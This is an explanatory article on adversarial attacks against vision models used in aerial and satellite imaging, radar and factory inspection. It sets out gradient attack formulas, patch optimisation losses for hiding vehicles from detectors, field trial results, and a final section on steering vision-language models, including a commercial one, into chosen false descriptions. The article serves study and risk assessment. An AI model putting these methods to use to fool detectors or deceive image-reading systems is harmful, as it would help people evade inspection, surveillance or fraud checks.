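# Adversarial attacks on remote sensing, radar and factory inspection systems, and what their failures cost

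## How an attack on a vision system works and how it causes a loss

An adversarial attack on a computer-vision system is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene or signal behind it, that makes a trained model give a wrong output. Most research on such attacks uses photographs of everyday objects. The same kinds of model are also used commercially in remote sensing to interpret aerial and satellite images, in radar to pick out objects from echoes, and in factory inspection to decide which parts are good enough to ship.

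In all three settings, a sensor records something, and a model turns the recording into a label or a score. The model's internal numbers, called weights, come from training on many examples. A person or a machine then acts on the output, with financial consequences: a tax office sends a bill, an insurer sets a premium, a truck brakes, or a factory ships or scraps a casting. An attacker wants to influence this last step, so fooling the model is worthwhile only if it is an easy and inexpensive way to do that.

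### The one-step gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. In published research, the alteration is usually small enough that a person would still label the picture correctly. Some attackers want a particular wrong answer, such as "good part", while others accept any wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) calls these targeted and non-targeted attacks. If the model has only two possible answers, the two kinds of attack are the same.

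The usual way to find the alteration borrows the machinery of training. Training needs a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is (the word has nothing to do with money here). A training program works out how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss changes with each pixel. The resulting list of slopes, one per pixel, is the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack that takes a single step:

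x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and x′ the attacked image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, the three researchers changed the label that a well-known photo classifier gave to a picture. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, and one of their networks got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

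Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes have a large effect because they add up across pixels. A model simple enough to work through by hand shows how. Suppose an inspection model multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results and reports a defect if the total is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A picture of a faulty part scores +0.5, so the line rejects the part.

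Now let an attacker change each pixel by 2/255, two brightness levels out of 255. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel lowers the score by less than a ten-thousandth, but all of them push the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

The score falls from +0.5 to about −0.28, and the faulty part ships. In general, the score shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. Adding pixels therefore increases the shift without making the picture look more altered.

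Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter because its effects mostly cancel out. In this example, the typical shift would be about 0.008, a hundredth of what the attacker gets. A model can therefore work on grainy images for years and still fail as soon as an attacker chooses the noise. Training on random noise does not help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues added it to their training digits, the network still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong.

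Real networks are not linear, though, so the sum is not a full explanation. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that a network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The sum explains how tiny changes can add up, but researchers still dispute what happens inside a deep network. The attack works regardless, and it is still used as a routine check, for instance in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

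### Many small steps, and training against them

If the loss bends, one long step in a straight line can miss the worst point nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. One of their defended models kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack but 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, so a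 vendor who tests only with the one-step attack will overstate a model's robustness.

Adversarial training is the main defence. The training program attacks its own model as it goes, and trains on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the worst permitted change δ to each image, and the outer part searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. PGD does the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with their one-step attack and cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε such training produces networks with no resistance to PGD, so they trained against PGD itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, this gave the 45.8%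 just mentioned. The defended model scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

Defended models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the two, the defended CIFAR-10 models keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under attack and between 82% and 94% on clean images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they keep 26% to 64% under attack and 50% to 84% on clean images, against 93.58% for an undefended reference model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench in April 2026 had 75.2% accuracy on clean images and 42.7% under attack. More data and larger models help up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levels off near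 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

The clean-image figure matters most to a factory or an insurer, because the extra errors on ordinary images occur every day, while an attack may never come. The protection also covers only the kinds of changes used in training, typically a small shift to every pixel. It does not cover a bright printed pattern that alters a few pixels drastically.

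### Where the change enters, and what it deceives

Everything so far assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker can edit the image file or data stream after the sensor has recorded it. A physical attack changes the object, the scene or the signal before the sensor records it, using paint, stickers, metal or a radio transmitter.

Digital attacks produce the most dramatic numbers because the attacker controls every pixel, but they require access to the system. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, points out that an intruder who can rewrite sensor data inside a network can also do far more destructive things there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that, for someone with that access, an ordinary cyberattack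 on the AI system is often more practical than a mathematical one. For example, a dishonest employee who can edit the image of a cracked part may well be able to change the "reject" result directly.

The argument fails wherever the attacker supplies the image, because the attacker then doesn't have to break in. Identity checks work this way. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that in the second half of 2020 the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. An insurer that accepts photographs from its customers is exposed to the same kind of attack.

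A physical attacker does not need to break into the system, but has less control over what the model receives, because distance, angle, light and weather all alter the pattern first. Attackers commonly compensate by computing a pattern that works on average across many simulated views. Scale is harder to overcome, since a single satellite image can span 11 kilometres. Czaja and colleagues conclude that subtly altering a whole scene of that size is implausible, and that a practical attacker would be limited to a few modest-sized regions. In RAND's drone trial, printed patches stopped working above roughly 100 feet, although they had worked almost perfectly as digital edits.

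A separate distinction concerns what the attack deceives. A printed patch deceives only the trained model: the camera records it faithfully, and a person who looks at the picture sees a vehicle with an odd pattern on it. Deceiving the sensor is another matter. A transmitter that sends false radar echoes puts objects into the recording that were never there, or buries real ones, and any processing of that recording starts from false data, whether a neural network does it or a human analyst. Zhang and colleagues note that transmitters of this kind could fool both, and draw the obvious conclusion that an attacker who owns one has no reason to bother with subtle noise aimed at the model alone. (The equipment has demands of its own, among them accurate tracking of the radar platform.)

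Which defences can work depends on whether the attack deceives the model or the sensor. If it deceives the model, an operator can retrain the model or have a person look at the doubtful images. Neither helps much if the sensor is deceived, so the operator needs a second source of information, such as another kind of sensor, another pass on a different day, or a site visit.

### What the attacker knows

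The gradient formula contains θ, the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. Researchers therefore classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inside and often builds a substitute model, computes the attack on that, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. A black-box attacker can also submit altered images to the target repeatedly and learn from its answers. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries, which is no obstacle with a public web service, but this approach is impossible where an outsider never sees the model's answers.

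Zhang and colleagues measured how much the knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple three-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked it with the one-step method under five assumptions about the attacker, and recorded how far its accuracy fell from 73%.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model, weights included | 8% |
| The training images and the model's design | 10% |
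| The model's design, but not the training images | 15% |
| The training images, but a wrong guess at the design | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

With ten equally common classes, blind guessing would score 10%. The attacker with full knowledge of the model pushed its accuracy below that, and the attacker with no knowledge caused most of the same drop. Secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, which is little help to anyone who has to act on the output. RAND still sensibly advises the Department of Defense to protect its weights and training data, because each piece the attacker lacks makes an attack slower and more expensive.

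Several features of the experiment limit how far the result applies. The team finished the work in August 2021 and chose the small network because it was quick to train; published CIFAR-10 models of the time were much more accurate. The attacker could alter every pixel digitally. The researchers suspect that the black-box attack did so well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so a substitute trained on one part of it closely resembles a target trained on another. The attack lost only two points when they blurred the substitute's training images to imitate a different camera, but a real attacker targeting a satellite programme or a production line would face larger differences than a blur.

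How well an attack transfers also depends on the target. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD attacks on a defended CIFAR-10 network. Attacks computed on an ordinarily trained copy left it with 86.0% accuracy, barely below its score on clean images, while attacks computed on a second defended copy lowered its accuracy to 64.2%. The 18% in RAND's test therefore shows what an outsider can do to a small undefended model under favorable conditions, and is not a forecast for any working system.

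### From a wrong output to a bill

These percentages don't measure financial loss. A model can fail on nine in ten images in a laboratory without costing anyone money, but a single misread image can be expensive if a valuable shipment depends on it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Department of Defense ask, for each system, whether an adversary wants to interfere with it, what that adversary could plausibly do, and what the attack and the remedy would cost. Five questions serve a similar purpose for commercial systems.

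1. Who gains? A homeowner may want a smaller tax bill, a supplier may want a bad batch to pass, and a rival may simply want the line to stop. NIST mentions a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, got fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He wore wigs.

2. What access does the attack need, and would the same access allow something simpler? Attackers who are after money tend to take the simple route. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers cited by NIST found 100 adversarial examples. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not computed any gradients.

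3. What does the wrong output trigger? An inspection model can err by a missed defect, where a faulty part ships, or by a false reject, where a good part goes to scrap, and the two rarely cost the same. It also matters whether a machine acts on the output at once or a person checks it first. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the surrounding process as a defence in its own right, one that may spare an organisation the loss of accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

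4. How soon does anyone notice? Zhang and colleagues allow days to weeks for developing a software fix and hours for installing it, but call the time to detection highly variable, since it depends on luck and on how often somebody makes spot checks. Once the defender has found an attack, retraining against that specific example is easy. An attack that hides something gives little cause to look, however, and the cost of each error multiplies by the number of errors that pass in the meantime.

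5. Who pays? It may not be the company that runs the model. A missed defect can travel to the customer, and from there to the customer's insurer; a building that a tax office fails to see leaves the other taxpayers to make up the difference.

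## Hiding vehicles from aerial cameras with printed patches

A vehicle detector takes an aerial photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its operator sets a threshold, usually 0.5, and ignores every box that scores less. To hide a car, an attacker has to push the scores of all the boxes around it below the threshold. One way to do this is with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on the car's roof or on the ground beside the car that makes the detector miss nearby objects.

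### Computing a patch for an overhead camera

The gradient attacks on whole images keep every pixel close to its original value. A patch can have any colours at all, but it covers a small area and has to survive a printer, the weather and a camera. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, started from random colours, pasted the pattern digitally onto cars in several hundred aerial photographs, and ran the photographs through a car detector. They then adjusted the pattern to lower this loss:

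L(P) = max s(P) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

P is the patch, and s(P) is the set of confidence scores for all the detector's candidate boxes in one image. Because the formula takes the highest score, each adjustment works on whichever car the detector is still most confident about. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. TV, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so smooth patterns score lower. The program uses the gradient to change the patch's colours a little at a time.

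The program alters the patch at random before each pass so that the final pattern works on average across many views. It rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, scales it to roughly its real size in the scene, shifts its brightness and contrast, and adds noise.

The smoothness term makes patches easier to print, and it also makes the attack stronger. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied its weight for strips placed digitally around a car. The strips lowered the detector's confidence by 33% without the term and by 81% with a weight of 1. At a weight of 40, the pattern was nearly a single colour and the reduction fell to 47%.

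Adding simulated weather during optimisation gave mixed results. Du and colleagues' roof patch for a street scene cut confidence by 60% when they included rain, snow and fog, and by 71% when they did not. Woo and Lee found the same and concluded that weather training is unnecessary, but their weather-trained roof patch was slightly more effective by another measure, mean average precision. This measure runs from 0 to 100% and combines finding objects with placing the boxes correctly. It fell from 56.22% on clean images to 5.98% with the ordinary patch and 4.10% with the weather-trained one.

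### RAND's Jeep in the desert

All of those figures come from edited images. RAND tested printed patches outdoors for its study of military AI. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with some buildings, dense foliage and open high desert, while a professional drone photographer filmed it in high definition from heights of 0 to 400 feet. They fixed one or more patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

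The team then ran three Faster R-CNN detectors on the footage. Two had been trained on different public collections of overhead images, mostly of built-up areas, and the third on RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The attack was white-box, and the team computed the patches to withstand changes of scale.

Applied digitally, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three models, but the printed versions did much less. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the unpatched Jeep a building, although all three drew a box around it in most frames. With patches on the Jeep, two of the detectors split it into two objects at about 100 feet. Above roughly 100 feet, the patches stopped affecting detection because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues published sample frames and this approximate ceiling, but no count of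 the frames in which a printed patch succeeded. It is also unclear whether splitting the Jeep counts as a success, since it gives someone counting vehicles one too many but doesn't hide the Jeep from someone searching for it.

Patches stop working above a certain height because their pattern blurs while the car is still recognisable. Suppose each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground from 100 feet up. From 400 feet, with the same lens, it covers 8 centimetres. A car 4.5 metres long shrinks from 225 pixels to 56, which can still be enough for a detector. A patch 1.2 metres long shrinks from 60 pixels to 15, and any detail narrower than 8 centimetres blurs into its surroundings.

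Zhang and colleagues estimate that at operational distances an attacker would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, which restricts the method to targets that hardly move. They show no calculation, but scaling patch width in proportion to altitude gives an even larger figure. If a one-metre patch fails above 100 feet, hiding from the same camera at 25,000 feet, the height of the aircraft in their comparison, would take a patch 250 metres wide. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, describe digital tests on military targets in which larger patches hid more but were also easier to notice.

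The football-field estimate depends on the lens, however. A telephoto lens that restored 2-centimetre pixels from 25,000 feet would make both the vehicle and the patch on its roof sharp again. The viewing angle is harder to overcome. In RAND's comparison, the aircraft is 250 kilometres away and less than two degrees above the horizon as seen from the vehicle, so a flat patch on the roof would appear at about 3% of its true length.

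### Printed patches that worked from higher up

Du and colleagues filmed from above RAND's ceiling, and their patches still worked. One camera was on a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres (131 feet) above a side street. The other was on a drone held at 60 metres (197 feet) over a car park with about 400 spaces. The team attacked YOLOv3, a fast detector they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They had full knowledge of the model and computed a separate patch for each place from hundreds of photographs taken there.

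The roof patch measured 1189 by 841 millimetres, the size of an A0 poster. As an alternative, the team laid three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around a parking spot, so that a driver could park there without altering the car. They used three of their own cars and recorded 5,783 frames with patches in place, a little under four minutes of video. The table gives the average confidence with the patch divided by the average without it, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

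| Scene | Patch and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Roof, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, 40 m | Roof, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, 40 m | Roof, moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Street, 40 m | Strips around car, sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |

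These ratios compare detection scores and are not miss rates. A car that normally scores 0.9 drops to 0.18 at a ratio of 0.2, well under the threshold. At a ratio of 0.746, it scores 0.67 and the detector still reports it. The white car was therefore hard to find in the sunny street but fairly easy in the sunny car park.

The strips worked better than the roof patch in edited images, where they cut confidence by 81% compared with 71%, but worse in print. Woo and Lee suggest, plausibly, that this is because the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which can be set precisely in an editing program but not when laying out printed paper, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

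Woo and Lee also report results for printed patches, but they credit that table to Du and colleagues. The scores and frame totals in the two papers match, so both report the same field test.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, report another test of a printed roof patch, using Du and colleagues' street scene, photographs and method of attack. The patch cut the average confidence of a YOLOv3 detector that had never trained on pictures of the street from 0.83 to 0.01. For a detector trained on 780 labelled photographs of the street, average confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.38, but the scores varied so much that the car must still have passed the detection threshold some of the time. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they filmed the cars again, so this may not be independent evidence either. They did shoot new footage of palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors to check whether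 motion blur would wipe out the pattern. Even with the blur, the patch cut the first detector's confidence from 0.92 to 0.11.

Another test of printed patches got results much closer to RAND's. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricted its designs to measured ink colours and a realistic appearance, and photographed them from almost straight above. The detector found the unaltered vehicles in 23 of 24 frames. The decals hid a vehicle once, at the closest range, where the detector's confidence fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Within the range of heights the researchers had simulated, average confidence dropped by only 0.024. They put an upper bound of 13.3% on the printed decals' success rate, but their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the sample was too small to show whether the attack was weak or did not work at all.

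*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead restyles the whole vehicle to match its surroundings, so that people overlook the attack too. The paper reports that the camouflage also works in the physical world and on detectors it was not computed for.

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the gap probably comes from how closely each team fitted its patches to the test scene. Du and colleagues computed theirs for one camera position, one height and one background, then tested them under those conditions. RAND fitted its patches to general image collections and tested them from a drone whose height and angle kept changing over foliage and desert. Its patches also had to look realistic, which rules out many patterns an unconstrained optimiser would choose.

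The studies also used different detectors and measures of success. Du and colleagues averaged confidence scores, so a patch could score well without hiding a car. RAND checked whether the detector had located the whole Jeep. Height in feet is a poor scale for comparing the results, because a patch's effect depends on the number of pixels across it, which also depends on the lens.

An attacker has a realistic chance against a fixed camera if they can stand where the camera is and get a copy of the model. That chance is smaller if the operator has tuned the detector to the site or chosen another model. Wang and colleagues tested a patch computed for YOLOv3 on a small version of YOLOv11, a more recent detector. After this model was tuned on the street photographs, the patch lowered its average confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the threshold.

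Their defence takes little extra work because it reuses the boxes that people have already drawn around cars in the training photographs. It blacks out everything outside the boxes and puts patches of random noise on the cars. A last round of training mixes the ordinary photographs back in, because otherwise the detector raises false alarms across the background. The defended detector kept an average confidence of 0.75 with the printed patch on the roof. On clean images it scored 0.92, compared with 0.96 for ordinary tuning. The strongest attack the team designed against it, on edited images, brought it down to 0.48, just under the threshold.

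### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video would defeat even a nearly perfect patch. If a patch works in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider that enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle accurately. According to a note, the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that the patch's success in one frame doesn't predict its success in the next.

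If the patch fails in 1% of frames, the detector finds the car in an average of one frame per hundred, whether or not the failures are independent. Independent failures would be spread out, so at 30 frames per second the chance that the car stays hidden for ten seconds would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, and for a minute 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, about one in 70 million.

But suppose that whether the patch works depends on things that change slowly, such as the viewing angle or a shadow, so that the outcome stays the same for two seconds at a time. A minute then contains 30 separate chances of detection instead of 1,800, and the car stays hidden for the whole minute with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74%. In the extreme case, the patch still fails in one frame in a hundred on average, but all the failures happen on one flight in a hundred, and the car stays hidden on the other 99.

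The field results suggest that a patch's effect changes slowly. In Du and colleagues' trial, the white car kept 75% of its normal score in the sunny car park and 20% in the shaded street. Place and light stay the same throughout a clip, and consecutive frames, a twenty-fifth of a second apart, share nearly everything else. The decal researchers likewise based their margin of error on seven independent poses, not on the number of frames. None of these studies reports how long a patch's success or failure lasts, so the two seconds above are only an illustration. RAND's 3.3 seconds is a sound average, but it can't be relied on for any particular minute.

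A patch's effect also depends on how the operator uses detections. In 3.3 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres. Software can link two sightings that far apart on an empty desert road, but much less reliably in city traffic. Many systems also record a vehicle only after several detections in a row, to screen out false alarms. A cluster of detections would pass this rule where isolated ones would not, so correlated errors sometimes help the defender.

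### Tyres on Russian aircraft

A much cruder attempt to confuse image recognition may already have taken place in war. Satellite photographs from August 2023 show a Russian bomber at Engels air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned tyres at a public discussion of AI in September 2024. According to Business Insider, she called them a "classic unclassified example" and said that when tyres are put on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" it from above.

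The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated the remark as US confirmation of Russia's intent. The Defense Post (2024) wrote only that the tactic "likely" aims to confuse image-matching weapons. That caution is warranted, because Moore's quoted words are about computer-vision models in general. They include no specific missile, test or failure rate, and no claim that any weapon missed. Some observers thought the tyres were shields. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature, and called the tactic's effectiveness unknown.

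The photographs show that there were tyres on the aircraft, and the remark shows that a senior US technologist regards clutter on an aircraft as a known problem for image recognition, but neither proves that the tyres saved an aircraft.

Her general point is still credible. Tyres are like the random patterns that researchers use as a control, because nobody has optimised either against a model. In Du and colleagues' edited images, random roof patches alone cut confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Wang and colleagues found that most detectors tuned to the site did far better, with average scores of roughly 0.78 to 0.90 when the roof carried a random patch. If the same is true of aircraft, tyres would make a model less reliable until somebody retrained it.

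### Traffic counts, car parks and stock

Civil operators use the same kind of detector. Wang and colleagues list traffic monitoring, environmental protection and disaster relief among the applications, and Du and colleagues add urban planning and economic forecasting. Investors count cars outside shops to help estimate sales, and a lender could count the vehicles in a dealer's yard to check that a loan's collateral exists.

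Hiding patches are poorly suited to most frauds involving vehicle counts. Each patch hides one car, so lowering the count in a full 400-space car park by 5% would require patches on 20 car roofs, all visible to anyone who looked at the image. A dealer who borrows against stock wants to inflate the count, which requires decoys instead. The more likely user is someone with a single vehicle to hide from a fixed camera, such as a lorry driver who dumps waste on protected land, although parking under a roof is often simpler.

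Distance also makes the satellite-based counts harder to fool. Du and colleagues present their results as a threat to the analysis of satellite imagery, but they filmed from 40 and 60 metres. In the sharpest commercial satellite pictures, a pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so an A0 poster would span only about four pixels by three. However, a vehicle missed in one video frame may be detected in the next, and a customer who buys one still picture a day doesn't have that second chance.

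None of these studies reports a financial loss. In the field trials, the researchers supplied the vehicles, and nobody used the detector's output to bill, lend or trade. If a patch did make a real vehicle count wrong, the cost would fall first on whoever relied on the count, such as a road authority that used it for planning or an investor who traded on it.

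## Altered satellite images and the models that read them

A poster on a car roof covers only a few pixels in a satellite image, so most researchers who attack satellite-image models alter the image file rather than anything on the ground. Their targets are models that label a whole scene, map its land cover, compare images from two dates or describe the picture in words, rather than the vehicle detectors discussed above.

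### A coloured square on repeated passes

In 2018 Czaja and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of adversarial examples for satellite images in visible light. They made all their changes digitally, but imitated a flat, opaque square of coloured tiles that a person could lay on the ground. Each tile was half a metre wide, and the squares were 30, 40 or 50 metres across. The team pasted them into the middle of pictures from Functional Map of the World, a public collection with 63 labels such as "crop field" and "hospital".

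A satellite returns to the same place every few days, and the scene changes between visits, so the team looked for one pattern that would work on every pass. They had full knowledge of the classifier and used 66 sequences of at least eight images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. With a pattern computed from the first pass alone, the classifier gave the label they wanted in 11.9%, 15.5% and 19.2% of images, depending on the size of the square. With a pattern computed from the first four passes, the rates rose to 31.3%, 44.5% and 53.1%.

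These rates cover whole sequences, apparently including the passes used to compute the pattern. A pattern computed from four passes in a sequence of eight could therefore score 50% even if it failed on every new pass. Much of the improvement may come from the attacker seeing more of the test images in advance. In one sequence, a square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building on the first pass but had no effect on the next, nearly identical image. The collection's images don't line up exactly, so the square moved slightly between passes.

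### Attacking features that many networks share

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, presented a black-box attack designed to transfer to many networks. A network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and its later layers combine these into categories. Networks with different designs often develop similar early layers, so a change that distorts these features in one network is likely to distort them in others.

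The attack starts from a substitute network. Xu and Ghamisi averaged ten images from different categories into a mixture that belongs to none of them. They then changed the image under attack, in five steps, to raise this loss:

L = L_mix + β · L_ce

L_mix increases as the substitute model's early features for the image become more like those for the mixture. L_ce is the ordinary classification loss, and the small weight β limits its influence. A variant stitches strips of the ten images together instead of averaging them. "Universal" means that the altered images work against many models, but the attacker still computes a separate change for each image.

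In one test, an attack using only the ordinary loss fooled an unknown network on 31.7% of images. Adding the mixture raised this to 64.6%, and carrying over part of each step's direction into the next raised it to 70.9%. The table gives the ranges for all the networks except the substitutes. The first two rows show accuracy, and the last two show the F-score, which combines the share of each land-cover type that the network finds with the share of its labels that are right.

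| Collection | What the networks do | Networks | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, aerial | Name one of 21 land uses | 15 | 90–98% | 17–41% |
| AID, from Google Earth | Name one of 30 scene types | 15 | 88–96% | 6–23% |
| Vaihingen, aerial | Label each pixel, 6 types | 13 | 69–84% | 15–48% |
| Zurich Summer, satellite | Label each pixel, 8 types | 13 | 66–83% | 32–67% |

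The attacker in this test had one large advantage, because the substitute model had learned from the same training images as the targets. An attacker wouldn't have that advantage against a company that trains on its own labelled images. Xu and Ghamisi give the step size as 1 without specifying the scale, which makes it hard to compare the strength of their attack with others. They didn't test any defences, but they published the altered images so that others could.

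### Right place, wrong kind of change

Customers who monitor land usually want to know what has changed since the last image. Semantic change detection compares two images of the same place and reports which pixels changed and how, for example from forest to bare ground. The model estimates the land cover at each date, predicts a separate mask of the changed pixels, and keeps the land-cover labels only inside that mask.

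*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) reports attacks on six semantic change detection models, using four image collections that cover cities, cropland and dryland, with pixels from 10 centimetres to 30 metres wide. The attacks used white-box PGD with ten steps and changed no pixel value by more than 2/255, or two brightness levels. In the main test, the attacker altered both images in each pair.

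Yu and colleagues count a changed pixel as correct only if the model detects the change and names the land cover correctly. On clean images, the models' average F-scores ranged from 61.5% to 76.0%. Under attack, these scores fell to between 8.0% and 11.3%. The score for locating changes fell much less, from 71–81% to 52–61%. An attacked map can therefore look plausible, with change marked in roughly the right places, while most of its labels are wrong. In three of the four collections, the models mislabeled at least 95% of the real changes they still detected.

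The study reports these falls as "attack success rates" of 85% to 90%, but the figures measure the proportion of the score lost, not the share of images fooled. Shifting each image by up to one pixel lowered the models' scores by only 1.4% to 3.2%. Random noise had almost no effect, although this comparison makes the models look a little more resistant to noise than they are, because the noise typically changed a pixel by half a brightness level, compared with up to two for the attack.

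An attacker needs access to old data as well as new to alter both images. Altering only the earlier image still cut the score by 60% to 73%, and altering only the later one cut it by 53% to 70%. That last change also lowered the score for the earlier, untouched image by 25% to 58%, so keeping old images in a secure archive may not protect the model's results for them.

Lowering a model's score doesn't necessarily help a fraudster. Someone who has cleared protected forest needs the model to miss the clearing, but this attack was untargeted and pushed the output towards any error. Depending on the model and the collection, it hid between 2% and 44% of the changed pixels that the model had previously detected, and made the model report change on 4% to 67% of unchanged ground. The 67% figure, for one model on cropland, would lead most operators to look for a fault. When Yu and colleagues aimed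 the attack at the change mask instead, the score for locating changes fell by 70% to 86%, but that figure also combines hidden changes with invented ones. They did not test an attack that hides one chosen change and leaves the rest of the map alone, which is what someone concealing a clearing would need.

Attacks computed on one model hardly worked on the others, with an average loss of 4.4%. The largest loss, 26.6%, was between two models that share an image-processing component. These results are consistent with those from 2022, because Xu and Ghamisi designed their attack to transfer, whereas the 2026 study simply passed PGD images from one model to another. Yu and colleagues, who tested no defences, warn against treating the low figure as protection, since a determined attacker could build a better substitute model or query the target.

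### Choosing the false description

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, so an attacker can choose the specific false answer they want it to give. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) took pairs of pictures, such as a residential area and a car park, and altered the first so that models described it as the second. They had no access to the models under attack and didn't query them while computing the changes.

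Their substitutes were five versions of CLIP, a family of models that turn pictures into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar content. The attack lowers this loss, averaged over the five:

L = [1 − cos(z, z_target)] + 0.5 · L_detail

Here z is the list of numbers that summarises the altered picture, and z_target is the list for the target picture, which the attacker wants the model to mistake it for. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way, so the first term falls as they align. L_detail does something similar for small parts of the picture. The program selects the most important half of these parts and moves each closer to matching content in the target picture. It takes 300 steps and can change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

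Fu and colleagues used 500 pairs of images from UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, another public collection, and asked each model for a one-sentence description. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | UC Merced image altered | SIRI-WHU image altered |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (commercial) | 50.0% | 70.6% |
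| GeoChat (built for remote sensing) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat (built for remote sensing) | 70.8% | 72.6% |

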